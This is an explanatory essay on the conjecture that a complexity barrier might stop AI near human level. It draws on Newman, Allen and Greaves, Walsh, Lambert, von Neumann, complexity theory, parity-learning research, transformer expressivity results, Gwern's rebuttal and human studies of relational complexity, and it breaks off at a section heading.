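# Could a complexity barrier stop AI from growing much beyond human level?

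## What is the complexity barrier, and who has argued for it?

The complexity barrier is a conjectured limit on intelligence. According to the conjecture, harder problems require a brain or machine to keep more facts in view, and the connections between those facts multiply. Somewhere past the ability of skilled people, this would make further gains in intelligence very hard to get. The conjecture is part of a wider debate about whether artificial intelligence (AI) will advance far beyond human level. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) ask whether progress will soon plateau near human level or lead to systems that outdo whole human organisations, but they leave the question open.

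The conjecture in this form comes from a single sentence by Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes about AI. In *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* (2023), he noted that the rocket equation makes it difficult to reach orbit from Earth and would make it nearly impossible from a moderately larger planet. Similarly, he suggested, "some sort of complexity principle" might make it "increasingly difficult" to raise intelligence far past the human level, because of the growing "number of facts to keep in mind and the subtlety of the connections".

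Newman supported the idea only with a footnote of other writers' thoughts on problems that may be too hard for any brain, and he offered no model or measurements. His essay also lists "the possibility of a complexity explosion" among several things that could slow progress, along with scarce computing hardware, a lack of training data better than what people write, and the way technical fields generally get harder. He said their combined effect was hard to predict. He thought modestly superhuman AI was quite possible, and he suggested indicators to watch but did not name a level at which progress would stop.

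"Human level" is a loose phrase, since people differ so much. Newman meant the typical person working on cutting-edge AI, a group he took to include many highly talented people. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, raised the problem in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), a paper against the idea of runaway machine intelligence. He asked whether the mark to pass is average intelligence or that of the smartest human ever. The most usable meaning is the performance of skilled people on the task in question. The best single expert is a higher mark, and a whole team is usually higher again. An AI system might outdo every individual chemist and still fall short of a chemical company, so a limit "near human level" could refer to quite different levels of ability.

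### What it means for facts to interact

A hypothetical patient has high blood pressure, weak kidneys and a painful knee. A doctor who considers these one at a time has three easy decisions: prescribe a tablet for the blood pressure, monitor the kidneys, and prescribe a painkiller for the knee. Suppose the kidneys clear the tablet from the blood, and the painkiller slows the kidneys slightly. In most people, the slowing is too small to matter. Weak kidneys without the painkiller still clear the tablet fast enough, and without the tablet there is nothing to build up. But when a patient with weak kidneys takes both drugs, the tablet builds up in the blood and an ordinary dose becomes an overdose.

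The doctor can reach that warning only by combining three facts from the patient's chart, because what each fact implies depends on the other two. The number of facts the doctor has to combine at once is called the interaction order, which is three here.

For this prescription, the patient's address, blood group and date of last vaccination are unrelated to one another, and a doctor could easily handle hundreds of such facts. But if the patient also starts a heart drug, the doctor has to revisit earlier decisions, because the new drug might change any of them. Most of the effort goes into working out how the facts affect one another, and a better memory alone isn't enough for that. Newman seems to have had this in mind when he mentioned subtle connections as well as the number of facts.

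### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Newman writes that problems get harder as more facts interact. If that is right, it holds for anyone who tries to solve them, whether a person, a committee or a machine.

A different claim is that minds get harder to improve as they get better. The technology writer Ramez Naam, quoted by the essayist Gwern, argued a version of it: building a mind twice as intelligent is probably more than twice as hard. This could be true for reasons that have little to do with interacting facts. As in most fields, researchers find the easy improvements early and then run out of them, and Newman listed that tendency as a separate headwind. The claim could also be false even if problems in general get harder with every interacting fact. For example, if engineers could always make an AI system more capable by running the same design on a larger computer, they would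 never have to solve a harder design problem.

The two claims overlap in the case of AI design, because designing an AI system is itself a problem with many interacting facts. Newman observed that as models and their training grow more complex, it gets harder to find improvements that don't interfere with earlier ones, and each new approach needs more re-tuning.

Another argument is that the world is too unpredictable for extra intelligence to help much. The footnote to Newman's sentence quotes an essay on why transformative AI is hard to achieve, which suggests that predicting the future "might be just too hard for brains alone, whether biological or artificial". Weather is the standard example. Forecasts are much better for the next few days than for the next few weeks because, as The Transmitter's *Is the brain uncontrollable like the weather* explains, small errors in measuring today's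 conditions grow into large errors in the prediction. A far more intelligent forecaster with the same instruments would have much the same problem, and the remedy is better instruments or steps that make the forecast matter less.

This kind of unpredictability limits what intelligence can achieve, but it doesn't settle how intelligent a system can become. A machine could surpass every human scientist and still fail to forecast rain a month ahead, and that failure would not be evidence for a complexity barrier. A slowdown in AI research would not be good evidence on its own either, because a shortage of easy ideas, money or chips would also cause one. Of the three claims, only the one about interacting facts is the reason Newman gave for his conjecture.

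### A ceiling or a rising cost

Newman introduced his rocket example by remarking that some technologies "eventually encounter fundamental limits". That suggests a ceiling, a level of capability that no amount of effort or resources could exceed. But his conjecture is only that progress gets "increasingly difficult", which means that each gain takes more effort or resources than the last, though no level is out of reach in principle.

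The rocket equation is itself a law of rising cost. A rocket has to carry the fuel that it will burn later, so the fuel needs fuel. If the exhaust leaves at speed *v* and the rocket has to gain a speed *s*, the ratio of its starting mass to its final mass must be

*m*(start) / *m*(final) = e^(*s*/*v*).

To gain twice its exhaust speed, a rocket must start out about 7.4 times as heavy as it ends up. The ratio is about 20 for three times the exhaust speed and about 55 for four times. Each further gain equal to the exhaust speed multiplies the ratio by about 2.7, but the formula has no top speed. Real rockets are limited by the weight of their tanks and engines, and by budgets. Steep enough costs can end a programme just as an absolute limit would, which may be why Newman moved between the two ideas so easily.

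If there is a ceiling, capability levels off however much anyone spends, so a laboratory with ten times its rival's budget ends up at the same level. If each improvement instead takes more resources than the last, adding resources always increases capability, and the pace of progress depends on how fast the resources grow.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of three. Together, these increase "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms, about 11-fold a year, which they round down to tenfold. Even if each fixed step in capability needed ten times the effective compute of the step before, capability would still rise by one step a year for as long as this growth lasted.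 Genewein and colleagues call such progress slow, and contrast it with the case where capability grows in proportion to effective compute and so rises exponentially.

Growth in compute cannot last forever, and Newman made the same point about research budgets. When budgets level off, progress that needs ever more resources will look very much like progress that has hit a ceiling. Telling the two apart requires adding resources and seeing whether AI improves further. A single plateau would not settle the question, since Newman expected AI to advance in a series of S-curves, each fast in the middle and flat at the end until researchers find a new approach.

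### The argument that a barrier would weaken

The case for AI going far beyond human ability usually starts with an argument that the British mathematician I. J. Good made in 1965. In a passage that Walsh quotes, Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine able to far surpass any person at all such activities "could design even better machines". He concluded that this would cause an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

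This process, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones, is usually called recursive self-improvement. Writers differ on how much of the work the AI must do for the term to apply. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies it to everything from humans doing almost all of the research to AI doing all of it, and to systems that build a wholly new successor as well as those that modify themselves.

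Good's argument depends on each machine being able to find the next improvement. A complexity barrier would make that doubtful. If every improvement requires the designer to combine more interacting facts than the last one did, a machine slightly better than its makers may face a much harder design problem than they did. Machines could still improve their successors, but each round might yield less than the effort put into it. Newman gives the example of a manufacturer whose research raises profits and whose profits pay for research, without explosive growth. The firm has annual costs of $10 million and spends $5 million on a process that is 3 percent more efficient. This saves $300,000 a year, so the firm takes more than sixteen years to get its money back.

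### The complexity brake

The closest earlier argument to Newman's is the "complexity brake", which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves described in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. They were responding to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected accelerating technology to bring about a "singularity", a point at which machines surpass all human capabilities, by 2045. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), which compares the two positions, reports that Kurzweil estimated the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate at the start of the century.

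Allen and Greaves thought that the deeper researchers go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Their main example was the brain. In a passage that the economist Arnold Kling reprints in *The Complexity Brake*, they wrote that a computer chip repeats billions of identical transistors, whereas evolution and the environment have refined every structure and circuit in the brain individually. So understanding the brain was "getting harder as we learn more". Kling thought the same was true of cancer and macroeconomics. One of his readers objected that the world had looked hopelessly complex before Newton simplified it, which is a fair point against any argument that knowledge only accumulates and never gets simpler.

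The brake was supposed to slow human scientists' progress in understanding the brain. Allen and Greaves thought a singularity might one day occur, but that it was a very long way off. To extend their argument from neuroscience to AI, they assumed that nobody can write the necessary software without a deep scientific understanding of cognition. In *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, a step-by-step summary of the argument, AI Impacts notes that they also applied the brake to building an AI from scratch, and finds too little support in their article to evaluate its claims about the speed of progress. The assumption about cognition now looks weaker, because developers have since built very capable language models by training large networks on text, without a detailed theory of the brain.

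Walsh applied the complexity brake to AI in 2016. He suggested that diminishing returns might come from the subject matter as well as from the algorithms. Even if AI systems improved exponentially, the problems they had to solve to become more intelligent might get harder even faster. He also raised the possibility that intelligence has limits which emerge from its own complexity. His analogy was Dunbar's number, a correlation between brain size and group size in primates that implies a limit of between 100 and 250 stable relationships for humans. This suggestion is closer to Newman's than anything in Allen and Greaves is, and it is just as tentative as Newman's. Walsh still predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, so he did not believe in a ceiling at human level. He disputed only the runaway growth that others expected to follow.

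Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, revived the term. His *State of play of AI progress* (2025) disputes *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which AI speeds up AI research first twofold and eventually a hundredfold within a few years. Lambert called this very unlikely. He argued that the systems that most exceeded people, such as the Go program AlphaGo, learned in settings that consisted entirely of the game, while AI research is open-ended and gives only a weak signal of what counts as an improvement.

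A year later, in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), Lambert declared himself "still a believer" in the complexity brake. He defines recursive self-improvement much more strictly than Forethought does, requiring a closed loop, bigger gains from each generation than from the one before, and no loss of efficiency as the process runs. He expects friction in AI development to break these conditions, so that progress looks more linear than exponential in hindsight. He also expects "momentous, socially destabilizing changes" within a few years. The brake he describes makes AI progressively harder to improve, but he does not place a limit at human level.

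So these arguments are less alike than their shared vocabulary suggests. Allen and Greaves wrote about how fast people can understand brains, and Lambert writes about how fast organisations can build models. Walsh comes closest to describing a limit on intelligence itself, in a short passage among several other arguments. They agree that progress gets harder, but this only slightly supports Newman's more specific guess.

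### Von Neumann's threshold

The phrase "complexity barrier" also has an older, nearly opposite meaning. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 5* credits it to the mathematician John von Neumann, although the passage it quotes uses the term "critical size" instead. Von Neumann meant a size above which machines can build machines more complex than themselves.

He started from the puzzle of how living things can produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and over the course of evolution far more complicated descendants, when machines seem able to make only things simpler than themselves. A machine tool, for example, is more complicated than the parts it makes, and in general a machine that builds another must contain a complete description of the product and rules for assembling it.

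Von Neumann presented the way out in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a 1948 lecture. He imagined a machine floating in a reservoir of simple parts. One component builds whatever a set of instructions describes, and another copies any instructions it receives. A controller runs the builder, then runs the copier, and places the copied instructions inside the new machine. If the instructions describe the whole assembly, it reproduces, because it uses them twice, once as a recipe and once as an object to copy. If the instructions also describe an additional device, the machine builds that too, and changing the device does not affect the machine's ability to reproduce.

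In lectures given in 1949 and published in 1966, after his death, von Neumann concluded that complication is "degenerative" below a minimum number of parts, meaning that a machine can make only machines simpler than itself. Above that minimum, construction "can become explosive", with each machine producing more complex ones. He put the minimum in the millions of parts for machines built from a dozen or two kinds of simple part, but admitted that he had neither a good estimate nor a proper definition of complication.

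Von Neumann's threshold is therefore the minimum complexity needed for self-improvement, whereas Newman's conjecture concerns an upper limit, and both could exist. Von Neumann's machine doesn't settle Newman's question either. It can build something larger and more complex than itself, but only from correspondingly larger instructions, which somebody has to supply. If a complexity barrier exists, it would lie in the work of finding those instructions.

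## How fast does difficulty grow as more facts interact?

The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of facts, and how much faster depends on how many facts each interaction involves. If any two of *n* facts might interact, each fact can pair with *n* − 1 others. Multiplying by *n* counts every pair twice, so there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, or 45 for ten facts.

For groups of three, there are *n* choices for the first fact, *n* − 1 for the second and *n* − 2 for the third. Any three facts can come up in six different orders, so the number of triples is *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6. For groups of *k* facts, the number is the product of *k* whole numbers, counting down from *n*, divided by the number of ways to order *k* facts. Mathematicians call this "*n* choose *k*". If groups of every size might matter, there are 2^*n* of them, counting the empty one, because each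 fact is either in a group or out of it, and so each additional fact doubles the number of groups.

| Facts | Pairs | Triples | Groups of any size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | about 1 million |
| 40 | 780 | 9,880 | about 1.1 trillion |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | about 1.3 × 10^30 |

A computer that checked a billion groups of facts a second could check every pair and triple of 100 facts in under a millisecond. Checking groups of every size would take about 18 minutes for 40 facts and about 40 trillion years for 100.

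Now suppose the computer becomes a thousand times faster. For large *n*, the number of pairs is close to *n*²/2, so a machine that checks all pairs can handle about 32 times as many facts (roughly the square root of 1,000). If it has to check all triples, it can handle about 10 times as many (the cube root). If it has to check every subset, it can add only about 10 facts, because each one doubles the work and ten doublings multiply it by 1,024. A computer that could handle 100 facts before the upgrade can now handle roughly 3,150 if it checks pairs, 990 if it checks triples, or 110 if it checks every subset.

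The compute needed rises in all three cases, and none sets a ceiling, but the last would look very much like one. Genewein and colleagues estimated that effective compute grows tenfold a year. At that rate, a machine that had to check every subset could handle between three and four more facts each year.

These figures apply to a solver that examines the groups one by one, but there is often a shortcut. Suppose the task is to find three numbers in a list of 1,000 that add up to a given total. The list contains about 166 million triples, but a program can take each of the roughly 500,000 pairs, work out which third number would complete the total, and look it up in an index. The interaction order is still three, but the work now grows with the number of pairs. So the number of combinations shows how much work brute force takes, but the difficulty of the problem itself depends on whether a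 faster method exists.

### NP-hard problems

Computational complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, even in the worst case. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has evidence that is quick to check. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* illustrates this with the travelling salesman problem, which asks whether a round trip through a set of cities exists within a given distance. Adding up the length of a proposed route is easy, but finding a short enough one is harder because even 20 cities allow about 60 million billion different round trips.

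A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem or proved that none exists. Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory's 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) reports that most researchers suspect these problems truly are hard, which would mean P and NP are different.

3-SAT is the NP-hard problem that most resembles Newman's interacting facts. The task is to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables that can be true or false, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Any one condition is easy to satisfy, but changing B to satisfy it may break another condition that mentions B, and repairing that one may break a third. A fast method exists if each condition involves only two variables, but with three the problem is NP-hard. So a problem can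 be very hard even if its facts interact only in threes, because the groups overlap.

For about 25 years, many complexity theorists worked from a stronger assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, under which the worst-case time for problems of this kind grows exponentially (Cook, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, 2026). In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their AI models had disproved it. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the proof-checking program Lean verified OpenAI's result with a slightly weaker bound that would still refute the hypothesis. According to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, the two computer scientists who proposed the hypothesis and a prominent sceptic of it are helping to organise an independent review. The headline of *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI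 Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) indicates that the review was still pending in early November.

Even if the disproofs hold, they may mean little for problems of ordinary size. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, a preprint written with Anthropic's Claude models, assumes they are correct and calculates the problem size at which Anthropic's algorithm would start to beat the best earlier ones. For a version of the task that counts solutions, with as many conditions as variables, the crossover comes at about 2^420 conditions even after several improvements to the method, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe.

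The new algorithms are still far too slow to put 3-SAT in P, so P versus NP remains open. In November the two companies claimed a result in the opposite direction, a proof that no efficient arithmetic procedure can compute certain easily defined expressions. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports successful machine checks of Anthropic's version but no documented full review by mathematicians. If the proof is correct, no efficient method can avoid some of these explosions in difficulty.

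### Finding out which facts matter

So far the solver has known what to look for, but in research the harder task is often to discover which facts matter. The standard mathematical example is the sparse parity problem. A learner sees strings of *n* random bits (zeros and ones), each labeled by whether the number of ones in *k* fixed positions is odd or even. The learner has to work out which *k* positions determine the label.

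Suppose the relevant bits are the second, fifth and ninth, and the learner has correctly guessed the second and fifth. Predictions from those two bits will be right exactly half the time, because the ninth bit is as likely to reverse the answer as to leave it unchanged. A completely wrong guess is also right half the time, so the learner can't tell from its score that it has found two of the three bits.

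*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) explains that a learner relying on averages of this kind therefore needs on the order of *n*^*k* queries. The slow part is searching for the right set of bits, not collecting enough data to identify it. If ten bits out of 100 matter, there are about 17 trillion possible sets, but about 50 error-free examples would almost certainly be consistent with only one of them.

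Barak and colleagues also trained a range of small neural networks on the problem, with 10 to 30 bits of which two to four mattered. The networks learned it, and the number of steps they needed grew roughly as *n* raised to a power proportional to *k*, though the growth was steeper on larger problems. In most runs the error stayed flat for a long time and then fell suddenly. None of a million trials succeeded unusually early, so the networks weren't simply guessing until they got lucky. Barak and colleagues found that training had been making steady progress that the error rate didn't reveal.

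If the labels contain no errors, a learner can solve sparse parity in only about *n*³ steps by treating each example as an equation and solving them all together. Even a little noise seems to make this method fail. Researchers believe that noisy sparse parity inherently needs on the order of *n*^*k* steps, and some encryption schemes rely on that assumption.

Most interactions in the world are easier to find than parity. In the case of the patient whose weak kidneys, tablet and painkiller together cause an overdose, a researcher who looked only at kidney function would still see more overdoses among patients with weak kidneys, because some of them also take both drugs. Finding that first fact narrows the search for the second, and finding the second narrows the search for the third. Finding a rule that depends on many facts takes *n*^*k* work only if knowing some of the facts, but not all,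 doesn't help predict the outcome.

### Solving it in steps

Intermediate answers can supply the missing clues. To find the parity of eight bits, a solver can combine them in pairs to get four results, combine those into two, and then combine the last two into the answer. This takes seven steps, each involving only two items. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) works through a smaller case, in which only four of the eight bits matter and the solution takes three steps.

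Seeing the intermediate results shrinks the search greatly when the relevant bits are unknown. There are about 186 billion ways to choose eight bits out of 100. If a teacher reveals the correct result of every intermediate step, the learner only has to find one pair at a time. That takes seven searches through roughly 5,000 pairs each, or fewer than 40,000 candidates in total.

Kim and Suzuki (2024) proved a result of this kind for a simple transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*. "Chain of thought" means writing out intermediate steps before the answer. When training included the correct intermediate results, the model could learn any such parity in a single update. They also proved that without those results, training with approximate gradients (estimates of which way to adjust the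 network) cannot succeed within a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of the number of bits. When the model had to generate its own steps, it could still learn efficiently if it had extra data for checking them.

The positive result depends on a helpful design. Kim and Suzuki gave their one-layer model a built-in function that turns the average of two bits into their parity, so it didn't have to learn to work in pairs. The hardness result also allows for worst-case errors in the gradients. Still, other work also suggests that intermediate steps help. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a much more favourable learning bound for parity over all the input bits when the model writes intermediate steps than when it doesn't. In an experiment in *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026), the parity rule involved more bits in each of 20 phases. A model that was allowed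 a growing number of intermediate steps stayed almost perfectly accurate throughout. Another model was trained on the same sequence but had to answer immediately, and its accuracy declined steadily.

So a high interaction order need not create a complexity barrier if the problem breaks into smaller steps and each step can be confirmed. A teacher can confirm the steps in a school exercise, but in new research nobody may know what the right intermediate results are.

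### Pairs and triples in transformers

The design of transformers makes some interactions harder for them to handle than others. Their central operation, attention, compares elements of the input in pairs. It gives each element a short list of numbers and uses these lists to score how relevant every other element is to it.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023), in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, asked what this implies for problems that involve triples. They considered two problems about a list of *N* whole numbers and a fixed number *M*. In pair matching, the network must report, for each number, whether adding another number from the list gives a multiple of *M*. With *M* = 10, for example, 3 matches 7. In triple matching, it must report whether adding two others gives a multiple of *M*, as adding 2 and 5 to 3 does.

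A single attention unit whose lists are three numbers long can do pair matching for an input of any length. Sanford and colleagues proved that one layer of attention units can't do triple matching unless the layer grows with the input. The product *mpH* must grow almost in proportion to the input length *N*, where *m* is the length of the lists, *p* is the number of bits used to store each number, and *H* is the number of units in the layer.

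The proof uses a puzzle in which two people each hold a set and want to know whether the sets share a member. In the worst case, they have to exchange at least as many bits as there are possible members. A small attention layer passes only a little information between different parts of the input, so if one could solve triple matching, the two people could use it to solve their puzzle with far fewer bits. That is impossible, so no small attention layer can solve triple matching. *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (2025) proves a similar limit using a different method.

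The theorem applies to a single layer that must give exact answers on every possible input, but working language models have many layers. Sanford and colleagues conjectured that deeper transformers can't do triple matching efficiently either, but they didn't prove it. Two layers are enough for the restricted version of the task that they used to prove the theorem. Two layers are also enough if the two other numbers are always next to each other, because the first layer can add up neighbours and the second can do ordinary pair matching. If all three numbers are close together, one layer is enough.

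*Fast and Simplex* (2025) describes a form of attention that compares triples directly and can solve triple matching, but its work grows much faster than that of ordinary attention. According to *Linearized 2-Simplicial Attention* (2026), the work for the exact method grows with the cube of the input length, so an input ten times as long takes a thousand times the work. In a small test with 16 numbers, *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations* (2025) found that ordinary attention lagged behind two methods with cubic growth in work as the amount of training data and the number of layers increased. All three did badly with very little data.

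Sanford and colleagues doubted that language models need pure triple matching. A sentence links a subject, a verb and an object, but a model can connect two of them first and then add the third, and the words are usually close together. The researchers expected most practical sequence problems to break into pairs in a similar way. The limit they proved therefore applies to one kind of network on a task that may be rare. It would not apply to a person with a notebook, or to an AI system that can write and run the short program for finding triples.

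### Why real problems are often easier

In the worst case, any fact might interact with any other, but usually most pairs don't interact. If each of 100 facts interacts with only four others, there are 200 pairs to consider instead of 4,950, and doubling the number of facts only doubles the number of pairs.

Herbert Simon, an economist and computer scientist, argued in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) that many complex systems are "nearly decomposable", meaning that interactions are strong within each part and weak between parts. Over short periods each part behaves almost independently. Over longer periods it depends on the others only through their overall effects, so someone studying one part can ignore most of what happens inside the rest.

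Suppose that 100 facts fall into ten blocks of ten, and that a single fact sums up everything about a block that matters to the other blocks. Checking every subset within each block means checking 10 × 1,024 groups, and checking every combination of the ten summaries adds another 1,024. The total is 11,264 groups, compared with about 10^30 if the facts were not divided into blocks.

"Nearly" is an important qualification. Medicine divides the body into specialities, and for most patients a kidney specialist can ignore a painful knee, but the overdose in the earlier example happens because an interaction crosses that boundary. Finding a good division can also be a hard problem in itself. A version of Newman's conjecture might survive if people have already solved most of the problems that divide neatly and the remaining ones are more interconnected. Whether that is true is an empirical question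 that counting combinations can't settle.

A solver can also get around the difficulty by accepting a nearly optimal answer, exploiting the fact that typical cases are often easier than the worst case, or changing the problem. Gwern Branwen relies on all of these in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, a reply to the argument that computational complexity will keep AI from mattering much.

### Gwern's reconstruction of the complexity argument

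Critics of the idea of powerful AI have usually stated this argument loosely. Gwern filled in the missing steps:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve are NP-hard or otherwise in a difficult complexity class.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only when the problems are small.
3. So the best agent can solve problems only slightly larger than other agents can.
4. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards.
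5. Slightly greater rewards have only small effects in the long run.
6. An AI that becomes the best agent will therefore have only small long-term effects.
7. If each AI has only small effects, so will all AIs together.
8. So intelligent AI will change little overall.

Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises, but considers each of the first five questionable or false. He replies to the first that proofs of hardness generally concern methods that find the exact best answer to every instance, including the hardest, and few people need such a method. A delivery company only needs a good route for tomorrow, and a warehouse owner whose robots see badly can paint lines on the floor for them to follow.

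In the travelling salesman problem, finding a nearly shortest route can be much easier than proving that a route is the shortest. Gwern reports that researchers have found provably shortest tours for instances of up to 85,900 cities. For a world tour of 1,904,711 cities, they had a route by 2007 that was within 0.0474 percent of the shortest possible. Eurasia Review describes a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden that Keld Helsgaun found in March 2003. By June, researchers had shown that no route could be even 0.01 percent shorter. Proving that his route was the shortest took until May 2004, and the whole computation used the equivalent of about 85 years on one processor.

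Tours of this kind are a favourable case because the problem is nearly decomposable, meaning that the best order of stops in one town hardly depends on the order in a town hundreds of miles away. For some other NP-hard problems, even finding a rough approximation is NP-hard. Noisy sparse parity appears to be hard in typical cases as well as in the worst case. So the first premise is false as a general claim, but Gwern's examples don't show that every valuable problem has an easy workaround.

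The second premise fails for similar reasons. Gwern cites a planning program that translated a satellite-scheduling task into a logic problem in the same family as 3-SAT, with nearly 20 million variables and 70 million conditions. The program found a plan in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation.

The third premise matters most for a complexity barrier. Complexity classes describe how work grows with problem size, but not how fast the solver is or how much hardware it has. Gwern points out that better code and specialised chips can speed up a computation by several orders of magnitude, and that a powerful agent can also acquire more machines. Whether these gains let it solve much larger problems depends on how fast the work grows. If the solver has to check every pair of facts, a thousandfold advantage lets it handle about 32 times as many facts, which is much more than "slightly larger".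 If it has to check every subset, the same advantage adds only about ten facts, and the premise is close to true.

Some solvers also do much better than others on problems of the same size. Deciding who will win from a given Go position, on boards of any size, may be even harder than the problems in NP, yet Go programs far surpass the best human players on the same board. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, in a passage quoted by Gwern, notes that if P and NP are different, the limit plausibly applies to human brains as well as to computers. To defeat humanity, he writes, robots would "merely need to be smarter than us" and have better imperfect rules of thumb than evolution gave people.

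Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, takes the opposing view that if P and NP are different, some problems will always have only approximate solutions, and that those solutions will improve through more hardware, not higher intelligence. The first claim is right for exact solutions in the worst case. The second doesn't follow, because someone may still invent a better approximation method that runs on the same machine. His argument is stronger for games such as checkers, where a program that already plays perfectly can't improve.

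Gwern responds to the fourth premise by arguing that small advantages often bring large rewards, especially in competition. He compares the chess program Komodo, rated 3358 in 2016, with Magnus Carlsen at his peak of about 2882. Under the rating formula, Komodo would be expected to score about 94 percent of the points against Carlsen. Gwern treats that figure as Komodo's chance of winning each game and calculates that it would win 99.8 percent of five-game matches.

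But his travelling salesman figures also give the fourth premise some support. Good approximations are easy to find, which keeps the problem from being a barrier but also leaves a more intelligent solver little to gain. If people already have a tour within 0.0474 percent of the shortest, no intelligence can shorten it by more than that. Such a small improvement is valuable if there is a rival to beat, but if the only benefit is the fuel saved, the gain is small.

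Gwern disputes the fifth premise by arguing that small advantages accumulate. A long project can fail at any step, so an agent that gets each of 100 steps right 99 percent of the time finishes without a mistake in about 37 percent of attempts. At 99.9 percent per step, it does so in about 90 percent. He also rejects the seventh premise, because people can copy a trained program onto as many machines as they have, while each human expert needs years of training. Many copies working together could therefore have large effects even if each was no more capable than a person.

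These last replies don't count against Newman's conjecture, though, which could be true even if small gains in intelligence had enormous consequences. Only the first three premises bear on how capable a system can become. Even if Gwern's criticism of those premises is right, some problems still grow steeply harder for any solver, human or machine, and no one should expect exact answers to large problems whose facts interact heavily.

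The point at which a person or machine reaches its limit depends on how much computation it has, how good its methods are and how interconnected the problem is. The growth laws alone don't set that limit, and human level has no special place in them. They do show when machines would end up close to people. If a skilled person could manage 40 facts on a problem that required checking every subset, a machine with a million times the computing power would manage about 60. If only pairs mattered, it would manage about 40,000.

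## Why would the limit lie near human level?

If difficulty rises steeply only far above human ability, AI could go well past people before the barrier mattered. Newman didn't explain why the barrier would be near human level instead. One possibility is that the human mind is already close to the best possible. Another is that the world is so unpredictable that weak and strong minds fail at about the same point.

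AI could also stall near human level because it lacks training data better than what people write. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* includes this among its other headwinds, but a stall with this cause would not be evidence for or against a complexity barrier.

### How many variables can people combine?

Graeme Halford and colleagues at the University of Queensland looked for the highest interaction order that people can manage. For *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), they showed bar graphs of invented figures on everyday topics to 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all experienced in reading this kind of data. Each participant had to choose the wording that made a description match the graphs.

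For example, in a two-way interaction, people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and the preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. A three-way interaction might add that the difference between carrot and chocolate is larger when the cakes are iced. In a four-way interaction, another variable changes how much the icing matters. The researchers chose such problems because they are hard to solve a few variables at a time. They also compared one four-way interaction with two separate three-way interactions, so that people had about the same amount to read in both cases.

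Participants were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and they did no better than chance on five-way ones. The University of Queensland (2005) reports that people working on the four-way problems said things such as "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". Halford and colleagues concluded that four variables are about the limit.

A later experiment of the same type, in *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, helps to separate the effect of the number of facts from that of the interactions between them. Of 86 people, 65 answered both questions correctly when each involved a single three-way interaction. With two separate three-way interactions, 63 did, so doubling the material made almost no difference. With one four-way interaction, 50 did. This fits Newman's idea that connections add difficulty of their own,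 at least for people.

The limit seems to rise as children grow up. According to *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric*, most two-year-olds can relate two things, most five-year-olds three, and young adults four. Research on working memory, which holds whatever a person is thinking about, gives similar numbers. When people hear a list of digits without knowing where it will end, they can usually recall only the last three to five.

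But people routinely solve problems with far more than four variables. One reason is chunking, or treating several facts as a single item. A doctor who knows the concept of "poor drug clearance" doesn't need to think separately about age, kidney disease and the painkiller that slows the kidneys. The limit of four applies to chunks, so it barely restricts how many facts they can contain. Chunking works only if a short summary captures what matters about each group of facts, which is the near-decomposability that Simon described.

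Writing removes much of the remaining limit. A five-way interaction between variables with two values each involves 32 numbers. To measure it, a person can subtract them in pairs to get 16 differences, subtract those in pairs to get eight, and carry on until one number is left. That takes 31 subtractions of two numbers each. The academics who ended up guessing could all have done this on paper. A team could also share out the first 16 subtractions, though each later round can't start until the one before is finished.

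The limit of four describes what one person can combine at once, unaided. It doesn't suggest that the mind is near an optimum, and a machine without the same limit might have an advantage. The size of that advantage depends on the growth laws from the previous section. If a solver had just enough computing power to check every group of four among 100 facts, a thousand times as much would let it check every group of six, but not every group of seven.

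### Do the limits of neurons apply to computers?

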